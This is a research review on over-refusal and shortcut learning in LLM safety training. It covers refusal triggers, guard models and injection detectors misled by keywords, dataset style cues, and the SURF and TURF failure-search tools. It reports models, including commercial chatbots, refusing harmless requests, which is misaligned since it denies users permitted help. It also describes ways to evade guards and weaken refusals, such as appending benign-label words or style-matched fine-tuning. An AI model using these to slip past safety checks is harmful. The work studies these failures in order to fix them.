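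| Wording of the harmless request | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Safety training caused these refusals, since the same Llama 3 model had answered nearly all of the triggers before that training. The exact words can't have mattered much, because changing them at Level 1 lowered refusals by less than one point. The model seems to have associated refusal with the objects and actions in the harmful requests, however they were worded.

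The decline at Level 3 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Level 3 requests are also vaguer, and models may refuse vague requests less often. Even before this training, Llama 2 refused the Level 3 requests much less often than the original triggers.

Xue and colleagues also compared activations in the later layers of Llama 2 after training it on refusals alone. Activations for the ordinary chat requests it refused were closer to those for the triggers than activations for the requests it answered were. But a model may already have started preparing a refusal in those layers, so two refused requests could have similar activations there even if they have nothing else in common.

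### Answering the triggers

If the training data contains a refusal of a request to steal documents from a cabinet and a helpful answer to a request to retrieve them legally, the word "cabinet" no longer predicts refusal. Xue and colleagues therefore replaced about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca with 248 triggers and helpful answers to them. In the table of results for Llama 3, the first five rows show how often the model refused harmless requests, and the last three show attack success rates on harmful ones.

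| Test | Before training | Alpaca | Trigger-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (ordinary chat requests) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM-8k (school arithmetic) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1k (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attacks: SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Attacks: JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
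| Attacks: HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The new data greatly reduced over-refusal on every test and slightly reduced the protection, but the model still refused 59.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. The paper says that refusals fell below their level before training, but its figures don't support this. None of the ten refusal rates for the two models trained with SFT, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, was below its starting point, though two of the ten rates in the other experiments were.

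The two training sets differ in size and style as well as in how closely they match the harmful requests, and a smaller experiment separates these factors better. Xue and colleagues built the harmless data from the Level 2 and Level 3 rewordings of the same harmful requests. The model refused 21.1% of the Koala requests with the original triggers, 54.6% with Level 2 data, and 60.3% with Level 3 data, about the same as with Alpaca. Harmless examples therefore helped mainly when they stayed close to the harmful ones. Attack success on SORRY-Bench was lower with the reworded data, at 3.5% and 4.2%.

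### A model that refuses arithmetic

School arithmetic shares few words with harmful requests, so refusal triggers can't easily explain why the Alpaca-trained Llama 3 refused 95.8% of the GSM-8k problems. If both experiments used the same settings, the model refused arithmetic more often than it refused the triggers. Xue and colleagues suggest that words like "inject", "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous but are normal in technical work. Such words could explain the refused database queries, but they don't appear in a problem about buying apples.

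The model may instead have learned to use the source of a request as the cue, answering requests that resembled Alpaca and refusing everything else. The trigger-matched data would break this rule because its harmless requests resemble the harmful ones in style. This would also explain how examples derived from harmful requests could fix refusals of arithmetic.

Results from other models suggest two separate problems. With Alpaca as the harmless data, Qwen2.5 refused 30.4% of the arithmetic problems and Llama 2 refused 51.2%. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that pass an automatic check, it refused none of the arithmetic problems but still refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Shared words and topics should produce this pattern. Trigger-matched data lowered the OR-Bench rate to 57.1%, again with no refusals of arithmetic.

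All of these figures come from searching responses for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A response that apologises and then solves the problem counts as a refusal, and a response to a harmful request without such a phrase counts as a successful attack, even if it is useless. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that keyword matching can't reliably distinguish partial refusals from cautious answers. But miscounting ordinary solutions as refusals is unlikely to explain the arithmetic result, because the search found no refusals before training. The Alpaca-trained model must have used refusal phrases in nearly all of its responses, though it may still have given the answer in some.

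### How training on one prompt changes another

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal through *learning dynamics*, the study of how training on one example changes a model's response to another. Suppose the model trains on a prompt x with response y. For a different prompt x′, the change in the log-probability of y after one small step is approximately

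Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. G is the change in the model's raw output scores that would reduce the loss on the training example, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. K measures how much training on x also changes the scores for x′. It consists of inner products between the two prompts' *gradients*, which describe how each score would respond to a small change in each parameter. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on one prompt has a similar effect on the other. The researchers apply the formula only to the first word of the response, because that word largely determines whether the model will refuse.

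A toy model shows how this works. Suppose its refusal score is the sum of one weight for each feature in a prompt:

| Prompt | "How do I" | "kill" | "my neighbour" | "a Python process" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmless | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Training the model to refuse the harmful prompt adds 0.1 to each of that prompt's three weights, which raises the prompt's refusal score by 0.3. The harmless prompt shares two of those weights, so its score rises by 0.2. A prompt about hurricanes shares none of them, so its score doesn't change.

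Now the model also trains to answer the harmless prompt, which subtracts 0.1 from the weight of each of that prompt's three features. The changes to "How do I" and "kill" cancel out, leaving 0.1 on "my neighbour" and −0.1 on "a Python process", so the model now tells the prompts apart by the features they don't share. But the harmful prompt's refusal score has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, because training on the harmless prompt also lowered the weights of the two features they share. This may be why the trigger-matched data raised attack success on SORRY-Bench from 1.4% to 8.0%.

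Real models are much more complicated, so Lu and colleagues estimated K from gradients. For each pair of prompts, they divided the overall size of K by its size for x′ paired with itself. They compared 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless lookalikes from XSTest with 25 ordinary prompts from Alpaca. The harmful prompts and the lookalikes were very similar by this measure and stayed that way throughout safety training, so SFT taught the model to refuse without teaching it to separate the two groups.

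XSTest uses similar wording for the two groups on purpose, so some of this similarity comes from the test. The harmful requests in a typical training set may be less similar to the harmless requests that users send. Lu and colleagues trace the similarity to pre-training, so the safety data didn't create it but did determine how much refusal spread because of it.

Refusal also spread beyond the lookalikes to ordinary prompts, such as one asking how a hurricane forms. Early in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's total probability for a list of refusal openings reached about 10% on these prompts.

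### Separating the lookalikes first

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues add a stage called *contrastive refinement* before safety training. It uses 250 harmless lookalikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts, but no responses. The training brings the activations of prompts in the same group closer together and pushes the two groups apart, with the strongest push on pairs the model finds hard to separate. It acts on a middle layer and leaves the later layers unchanged. Ordinary safety training follows, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts.

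The researchers prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the similarity of two prompts' activations limits how large K can be. Making the activations less similar lowers this limit, though it doesn't guarantee that K itself falls. The researchers measured K between harmful prompts and lookalikes and found that it did fall substantially.

They compared the method with ordinary safety training and with a version that added the XSTest prompts and helpful answers to the SFT data. The second comparison is needed because otherwise only the contrastive method would have included lookalikes in training. The table shows the share of OR-Bench prompts that each model answered and the share of its responses to harmful prompts that a guard model judged safe.

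| Model and measure | Ordinary training | XSTest answers added | Contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B), OR-Bench answered | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B), safe responses | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), OR-Bench answered | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), safe responses | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 (8B), OR-Bench answered | 59% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama 3 (8B), safe responses | 93% | 91% | 91% |

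The gains on OR-Bench are large and came with little loss of safety. On XSTest, the models answered 93% to 98% of the prompts, but the contrastive stage had used those same prompts. The stage also lowered Llama 3's accuracy on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred the two larger models' answers to those of the ordinary version only 46% of the time.

A later comparison was less favourable to the contrastive method. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models with the contrastive method and with plain SFT on data of the same kind, including 100 harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. The contrastive method did better in only 7 of 15 comparisons, and in two of six on the two tests that had supplied no training prompts. Chen and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they used chatbots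 that already had safety training, whereas Lu and colleagues meant their stage to come before it. Still, the result suggests that a good set of answered lookalikes may provide much of the benefit without a separate stage.

Chen and colleagues also propose a more specific account of how refusal spreads. The gradients of different harmful examples point in similar directions, so their effects add up. These combined gradients resemble the gradient for refusing a lookalike more than the gradient for answering it, so training on harmful requests favours refusing lookalikes too. The helpful examples are more varied, and their gradients reinforce one another less. A training set can therefore contain correct answers to lookalikes and still push the model towards refusing them.

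### Questions and orders in guard data

Guard models can learn the same kind of cue from how developers word the training prompts. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) studied the synthetic training data of WildGuard, the guard that an added apology could mislead. They found that the harmless prompts tended to be questions, while the harmful ones tended to be orders, such as "Write a blog post".

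To find words associated with each label, they used *local mutual information*:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is how often the word w occurs with the label y, and the logarithm measures how much the word raises the probability of that label. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are harmless, and "how" appears in 180 harmless prompts and 20 harmful ones. With base-2 logarithms, the score of "how" for the harmless label is 0.18 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.15. A word that appears in only two prompts, both harmless, scores 0.002, although it predicts the label perfectly. The measure therefore favours common words, which makes it good at finding sentence frames. In WildGuard's data, the five strongest signs of a harmless prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can".

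Tasawong and colleagues then tested whether guards used these words. They made random lists of words associated with harm and found that WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, flagged longer lists more often. Lists of random words from the guards' vocabulary didn't show this pattern. But a list of disconnected words is a strange input, and some of the words may have suggested a harmful subject.

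Adding words to real prompts is a better test. The researchers took 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench and appended up to 100 words associated with the harmless label. NemoGuard's misses rose from about 40 to 135, or 20% of the prompts, while WildGuard's rose from about 5 to 20, or 3%.

The researchers also argue that WildGuard does worse when the words in a benchmark differ from those in its training data. They measured the share of words in each set of prompts that came from the two lists.

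| Prompts | Words linked to harmless label | Words linked to harmful label |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, harmless | 33.0% | 16.5% |
| Training data, harmful | 9.6% | 34.4% |
| XSTest, harmless | 29.4% | 13.2% |
| XSTest, harmful | 36.2% | 13.5% |
| OR-Bench, harmless | 14.6% | 29.8% |

On XSTest, where the harmless prompts resemble those in training, 98.4% of WildGuard's flags were correct, compared with only 39.9% on OR-Bench, where the harmless prompts use more of the words linked to harm. This fits the keyword explanation, but OR-Bench's prompts are also difficult for other reasons. Only 46.1% of NemoGuard's flags on OR-Bench were correct, and 52.7% of those from a third guard, ShieldGemma.

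XSTest's harmful prompts are evidence against a strong form of the explanation, in which WildGuard relies mainly on keywords. Judged by these words alone, the prompts look even more harmless than the harmless training prompts, so such a guard would have let most of them through, but WildGuard flagged 91.5%. Keywords influence its decisions, especially in doubtful cases, but don't usually determine them.

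Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of keywords without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, ran WildGuard on the shuffled version and subtracted a fraction of that score from the original one. Shuffling is meant to destroy the meaning and leave only the keywords' effect. At full strength, correcting for words linked to harm raised the share of flags that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 93.6% to 86.3%. A shuffled prompt about building a weapon is still recognisably about a weapon, so the correction probably removed useful information along with the shortcut.

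Probes may depend more heavily on words. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of safety probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after an ablation of the prompts' wording. If the ablation had only removed the information the probes needed, their AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5, which is chance. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probes usually ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones, so the ablation seems to have reversed the cue. This is strong evidence that the probes used the cue, but the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much worse they would perform without it.

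### Trigger words in injection detectors

Some words are typical of prompt injections, such as "override" and "sudo", a command that gives a computer user extra powers. Li and colleagues measured whether these trigger words lead guards to flag harmless prompts. They compared 113 harmless prompts, each containing three trigger words, with nearly 4,000 other harmless prompts. They then removed the trigger words from the 113 prompts and tested five guards again.

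| Guard | Other harmless prompts flagged | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns give the fairer estimate of the trigger words' effect, between 0.9 and 30.1 points, because they compare the same prompts with and without the words. The paper emphasises the difference between the first two columns, which is as large as 49 points, and attributes it to inserting a single trigger word. But those columns compare different prompts, and each prompt in the second column has three trigger words. The words account for about three quarters of that difference for ProtectAI v2, but less than a quarter for LakeraGuard, so something else about the 113 prompts must have caused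 most of LakeraGuard's false alarms. Deepset flagged almost all of the prompts with or without the words.

Removing three words can also leave a prompt ungrammatical or change its meaning. Li and colleagues describe a control that instead inserts ordinary technical terms of similar length. They say it didn't raise refusals, but they give no figures.

The researchers also ran the trigger-word test on chatbots trained with SecAlign and StruQ. These results are weaker evidence about refusal, because they asked the models to judge whether each prompt was an injection instead of responding to it. The SecAlign version of Llama 3 classified 18 of the 113 prompts as injections, compared with 8 for the undefended model. The SecAlign version of Mistral classified none as injections, although it was trained on the same kind of attacks.

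## Formatting, style and the mixing of datasets

A chatbot's training data usually combines many datasets, such as maths problems, programming tasks and requests the chatbot should refuse. Different people or models wrote each dataset, so each has its own layout, vocabulary and typical length. If these features show which dataset a prompt came from, and nearly every prompt in that dataset calls for the same behaviour, the chatbot can use them to choose its behaviour. Unlike a refusal trigger, this cue needn't be a particular word or phrase.

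### How easily a classifier recognises the source

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, took 50,000 conversations from each of seven collections of chats with language models. They deleted obvious giveaways, such as the placeholders that one collection uses for names, and hid the chatbots' responses. A simple classifier given the remaining user messages identified the right collection 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

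On three of the collections, accuracy at identifying the source was 72.5% with all the user's messages and 68.8% with only the first. Converting the text to lower case reduced accuracy by less than a point. Using only the number of messages and words gave 38.8% accuracy, a little better than chance. Suh and Chang then balanced pairs of collections by topic, type of task, kind of follow-up and length. Accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Stripping out markers and balancing topics therefore does not hide the source.

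HH-RLHF, the safety dataset, was the most recognisable collection, with 86% of its conversations identified correctly. Crowd workers wrote it following task instructions, which may explain why it stands out from chats that people started for their own purposes. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes similar traces in the web text used for pre-training. These experiments trained classifiers to identify the source of a text, so they show that the cue is available, but not whether a safety model uses it.

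In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) looked for this cue in safety probes that had to separate malicious prompts (harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections) from harmless ones. The study used 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so in those 11 a prompt's source determined its label.

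When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama 3.1 reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead tested on a dataset left out of training, repeating this for each dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.912. For three other models, it fell from above 0.99 to between 0.83 and 0.92. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations with up to 96.6% accuracy.

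This drop could occur because the probe learned to recognise sources, or because its training data lacked the kind of attack in the missing dataset. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, so a perfect match between source and label can't be the whole cause.

To find the features responsible, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. A probe gives each feature j a weight w_j, and Fomin measured how well that weight survives the loss of a dataset:

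r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Here w_j^(−i) is the weight after training without dataset i. If a feature has a weight of 0.8 with all the datasets and 0.1 when one of them is missing, its score is 0.125, and the probe had learned that feature mostly from the missing dataset. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama, 14 scored below 0.5. But removing those 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 features caused the drop.

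Information about which dataset an example came from may also be hard to separate from information about harm. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, the probe became 1.75 points less accurate on unfamiliar datasets. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

### Searching for failures with SURF

Murray and colleagues call the general problem *chunky post-training*. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from separate chunks, and each chunk demonstrates a behaviour without showing when not to apply it. For example, a set of refusals rarely includes similar-looking requests that should be answered.

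Their tool for finding the resulting failures is SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). It only needs to send prompts to a model and read the responses, so it works on commercial chatbots. The user supplies a description of the failure, such as refusing a harmless request. SURF also has a long list of *attributes*, short descriptions of prompts such as "The query is in Russian", which a language model extracted from the training prompts of an open model. It then repeats four steps:

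1. Sample up to five attributes and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test.
3. Have a judge model score each response from 0 to 100 by how clearly it shows the failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts so far, and give more weight to their attributes in the next round.

The weight of an attribute a is

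w(a) = Σ_j s_j · 1[a ∈ A_j]

where s_j is the score of the j-th prompt that SURF has kept, A_j is the set of attributes behind that prompt, and 1[a ∈ A_j] is 1 if the set includes a and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose SURF has kept three prompts, with scores of 90, 80 and 30. An attribute behind the first two has a weight of 170, and an attribute behind only the third has a weight of 30, so SURF will pick the first attribute nearly six times as often. A search usually settles after 5 to 15 rounds. Different searches settle on different failures, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 at once.

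### Tracing failures to the data with TURF

A second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), looks for the training examples behind a failure. It needs the training data, which few companies publish, so Murray and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3. The research institute Ai2 made this model from Llama 3.1 and released all of the roughly 940,000 SFT examples it used.

A language model first writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response, and software groups similar prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Given a prompt and a faulty response, TURF does the following:

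1. It describes the faulty response and selects the features most responsible for the failure.
2. It finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that are most similar to each of those features.
3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions occurs among the matching examples.
4. It compares these counts for the features of the failing prompt and reports the feature with the highest count as the likely trigger.

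Tülu 3 sometimes answered questions about language with program code when the questions used formal vocabulary. Elaborate wording appeared in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

TURF doesn't compare its counts with how common a feature is in the whole training set, so a very common feature can rank first even if it is unrelated to the failure. Its output is a hypothesis, and testing it requires changing the data or the prompt.

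### What Tülu 3 learned by accident

Murray and colleagues changed the data in response to one failure. Tülu 3's training mix includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them credit an invention to the wrong person, such as by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses deny that the person invented it. The trained model also denied correct attributions when a question had the same form. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not.

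They retrained the model with different numbers of these denials and of correct answers about true inventions. Removing denials or adding correct answers made the model deny fewer true inventions, and every version still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The versions differed only in their data, so this is good evidence that the 250 examples caused the model to deny true inventions, although they make up less than 0.03% of the mix. Leaving out the rest of the push-back dataset also lowered the rate of denials, so the parts of that dataset reinforce one another.

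The closest parallel in refusals involves the iPhone 13. The training data contains several refusals to give technical details of the phone, apparently because the details were confidential, and Tülu 3 then refused a range of harmless questions about it. Murray and colleagues found the examples with a keyword search but didn't retrain the model without them, so the link is plausible but less certain than the one for inventions.

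One of the maths datasets used to train the language model Tülu 3 has LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses use sympy, a programming tool for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so when it writes a call to the tool it may invent the result. Adding LaTeX markup to problems from another maths dataset, without changing their meaning, raised the model's use of sympy by 50%. Its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong.

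Tülu 3 also learned to give short answers to prompts laid out like its datasets for extracting information from a text, which have headings such as "Context:" and ask for a yes or no. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, into this layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, was barely affected, so the layout hadn't simply made the questions harder.

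These habits distort test results in both directions. A benchmark whose layout triggers them can make a model look less capable than it is, and a safety benchmark laid out like the refusal data could make a model look safer than it is.

### Harmless requests that commercial models refused

Murray and colleagues also ran SURF on commercial models from late 2025. GPT-5.1 refused a balanced educational request about the Holocaust, Claude Haiku 4.5 wouldn't give details of how factories make computer chips, and Grok 4.1 refused an ordinary request about a timetable. For each model and type of failure, the researchers reported the percentage of the search's 75 final outputs that were real failures.

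| Model | Refused a harmless request | Wrongly contradicted the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% |

These percentages come from a search for failures and don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Fifteen searches of ten rounds each would try 54,000 prompts and keep the 75 with the highest scores. A model that refused those 75 and answered all the others would get 100% in the table, though it had refused only 0.14% of the prompts. Even that figure wouldn't apply to ordinary use, because SURF moves towards prompts that produce failures. The 1% for Opus 4.5 means the search found almost no unjustified refusals, which is encouraging but doesn't prove there are none.

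The failures recurred across different wordings and repeated samples. Murray and colleagues rewrote the 45 best prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version. For most types of failure, the average rate was in the tens of percent.

Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures in Claude models, either because those prompts describe the right behaviour or just because they put text before the question. An experiment with Tülu 3 supports the second explanation. The model denied a true invention less often when other exchanges came before the question, even when those exchanges were themselves denials. The training examples were short questions with nothing before them, so a question later in a conversation no longer looked like one of them.

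As with Sonnet 4.5's refusal of the request about invoices and vouchers, the cause of these refusals remains uncertain without the companies' training data.

### Whether later training removes the habits

Ai2 trained Tülu 3 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and published the model after each stage, so Murray and colleagues could track behaviours from one stage to the next. They added a behaviour's suspected trigger to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the behaviour appeared.

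The researchers report three habits in detail: very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, Python code with no introduction, and a particular layout for maths solutions when the question has a long preamble. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which. The habits generally persisted. The invented sympy results did too, even though the last stage included maths problems, for which a wrong answer earns no reward.

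Increasing model size didn't solve the problem either. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were trained on the same SFT data, and all of them learned the habits that Murray and colleagues compared, the smallest most consistently. The evidence covers only a few habits in one family of models, and the experiments that changed the training data stopped before reinforcement learning. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that later training stages will remove an artifact in the SFT data.

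### Harmless training in a single style

A dataset can weaken a model's refusals even if it contains no harmful requests. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) first tested 36 chatbots on 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks. They separated each request into its harmful subject and a style pattern such as "create a list of". 32 of the 36 models had a higher attack success rate with the style pattern than with the subject alone. This comparison is hard to interpret because a subject alone isn't a clear request, and a model may respond to it with a harmless definition.

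Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. They made several versions of 1,000 harmless instructions, including requests for lists, requests for poems and plain versions with no style pattern. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 on these versions and tested each copy on the harmful requests in every style.

Attack success rose after all of the fine-tuning, as earlier researchers had found with harmless data. But it rose most when the harmful requests had the same style as the training data. Replacing some of the styled instructions with plain ones largely removed this extra increase. It made little difference whether the style pattern came at the start or the end of the instruction.

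The harmful subjects were the same in every style, so the extra increase must come from the match between training and test style. Every request for a list received a helpful answer during fine-tuning, and the model seems to have learned that such requests should be answered helpfully.

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy, *SafeStyle*, which adds a small number of safety examples in the same style as the rest of the data. They rewrote 50 harmful requests with safe responses to match each style and mixed them into 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 for harmful requests in the same style as the fine-tuning data.

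| Style of the fine-tuning data | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | Safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News stories | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Program code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching the style made a large difference for poems, legal documents and Shakespearean English, but almost none for lists. It also made little difference on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 instructions in many styles, where attack success fell by 4.5 points with matched examples and 3.7 with mixed ones. Style matching is therefore most useful when a developer fine-tunes a model for one unusual kind of writing, such as legal documents.

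Like the trigger-matched data, the added examples stop a cue from predicting the response. SafeStyle lowered the quality of ordinary answers only slightly. Fine-tuning on legal documents raised Llama's win rate in that style by 16.4 points with SafeStyle and 19.7 without any safety examples. But that comparison used ordinary instructions, so the win rate is little evidence of whether the model now refuses harmless legal requests that sound dangerous.

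### Grammar tied to a subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models associate a subtle feature of style, the grammatical pattern of a sentence, with a subject area. They made 21,606 training sentences from facts in Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact a single pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. Sentences about a place and its country, for example, linked the two with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". Sentences about genres used a different pattern with much the same meaning.

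They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, to complete these sentences, then tested each size on altered versions. The table shows how often the models gave the correct completion.

| Test sentence | 1B parameters | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Synonyms, same grammar | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Antonyms, same grammar | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Random words, same grammar | 24% | 22% | 13% |
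| Paraphrase, different grammar | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Wording from another kind of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Accuracy fell by roughly half when a sentence was phrased like those about another kind of fact, and larger models did no better. Replacing words with their antonyms barely changed accuracy, so the models' answers depended little on the relationship the sentence described. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to associate grammar with subject matter and that this association could override meaning.

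The random-word sentences are evidence against a purely grammatical explanation. They kept the sequence of parts of speech, yet accuracy was below 25%, so the models also needed roughly the right words. The design also made the pattern unusually useful, because the sentences state only that two things are related. A film, for example, has both a genre and a country of origin, and often the model could determine which one to give only from the pattern. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a cue when the data contains few others, but it doesn't show that the model would follow the cue over a clear instruction.

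To look for the effect in existing models, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a training collection that puts many tasks into fixed templates. For each input, they separated the templates that led the model to a correct answer from those that didn't, then reworded all of them with synonyms. When classifying the sentiment of short texts, OLMo 2 was right 85% of the time with the reworded templates that had originally worked and 48% of the time with the others. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 36%.

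Some of that gap would appear without any shortcut, because a template that worked may be a clearer instruction, and a reworded version of it would be clearer too. OLMo 2 is also the only model in the comparison known to have trained on this data.

The same researchers tested refusals by adding text in the style of other training datasets to 1,000 harmful requests. Text from a reasoning dataset, which contains no refusals, lowered OLMo 2's refusal rate in nine of ten variants, in one case almost to zero. This would be expected if the model had learned to answer prompts in that style. But text from maths datasets raised the refusal rate in eight of ten variants. The added text may also have given the model a different task. The experiment shows that irrelevant text can greatly raise or lower a model's refusal rate, but it gives weaker support to any one explanation.

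### Auditing a mixture for unexpected correlations

SURF starts from a trained model's failures. A developer could also look for suspicious correlations in the data itself, without deciding in advance what to look for. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for Tülu 3's SFT data. They had another language model read each text and used a sparse autoencoder to record which of about 65,000 features were present. They then measured how strongly each pair of features i and j went together, using *normalised pointwise mutual information*:

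NPMI(i, j) = log( p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)) ) / ( −log p(i, j) )

Here p(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. If each feature occurs in 1% of texts and they occur together in 0.8%, the score is about 0.91. Many pairs score highly for uninteresting reasons, as "dog" and "pet" would, so the method discards pairs whose descriptions have similar meanings.

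In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for maths, lists and LaTeX in the prompt were correlated with a feature for hope in the response. The correlation came from a set of maths solutions that ended with "I hope it is correct". The developers had instructed the model that generated the solutions to use this phrase as part of a fixed format. Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to find correlations in the same data, and it did not find this one.

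They then wrote new prompts to see what triggered the phrase. Tülu 3 used it mainly when a maths problem had several parts and described a character. It also used the phrase in some programming tasks with those features, so the behaviour had spread beyond the subject it came from. The ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 never used the phrase.

Murray and colleagues found the same correlation in over 100,000 training examples and tested it by retraining models. Models trained on data without the phrase never produced it, while those trained on a mix of examples with and without it produced it at a rate that depended on the proportions. Together, the two papers trace the artifact from an instruction given to a data-generating model, to a correlation in the data, to a behavior that disappears when the data changes.

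Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a similar audit to predict the effects of preference optimisation. Their main dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs of responses, according to Goodfire's summary of the work, *predictive data debugging*. They measured which features were more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, trained Llama 3.1 with DPO, and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. Predictions for features across the whole dataset were close (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because many of these groups make up only about 0.1% of the data.

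The audit also found pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, and after DPO the model refused fewer harmful requests. These pairs taught the wrong behaviour directly rather than through a shortcut, but a developer who looked only at average quality would miss the problem just as easily.

DPO increased the model's use of bold type, emoji, tables, dividing lines and dashes. When Bhalla and colleagues altered the training to suppress one of these, the others usually declined too. The model or the detection tools seem to group these habits partly as a single style, so an experiment that suppresses one formatting cue may be testing several at once.

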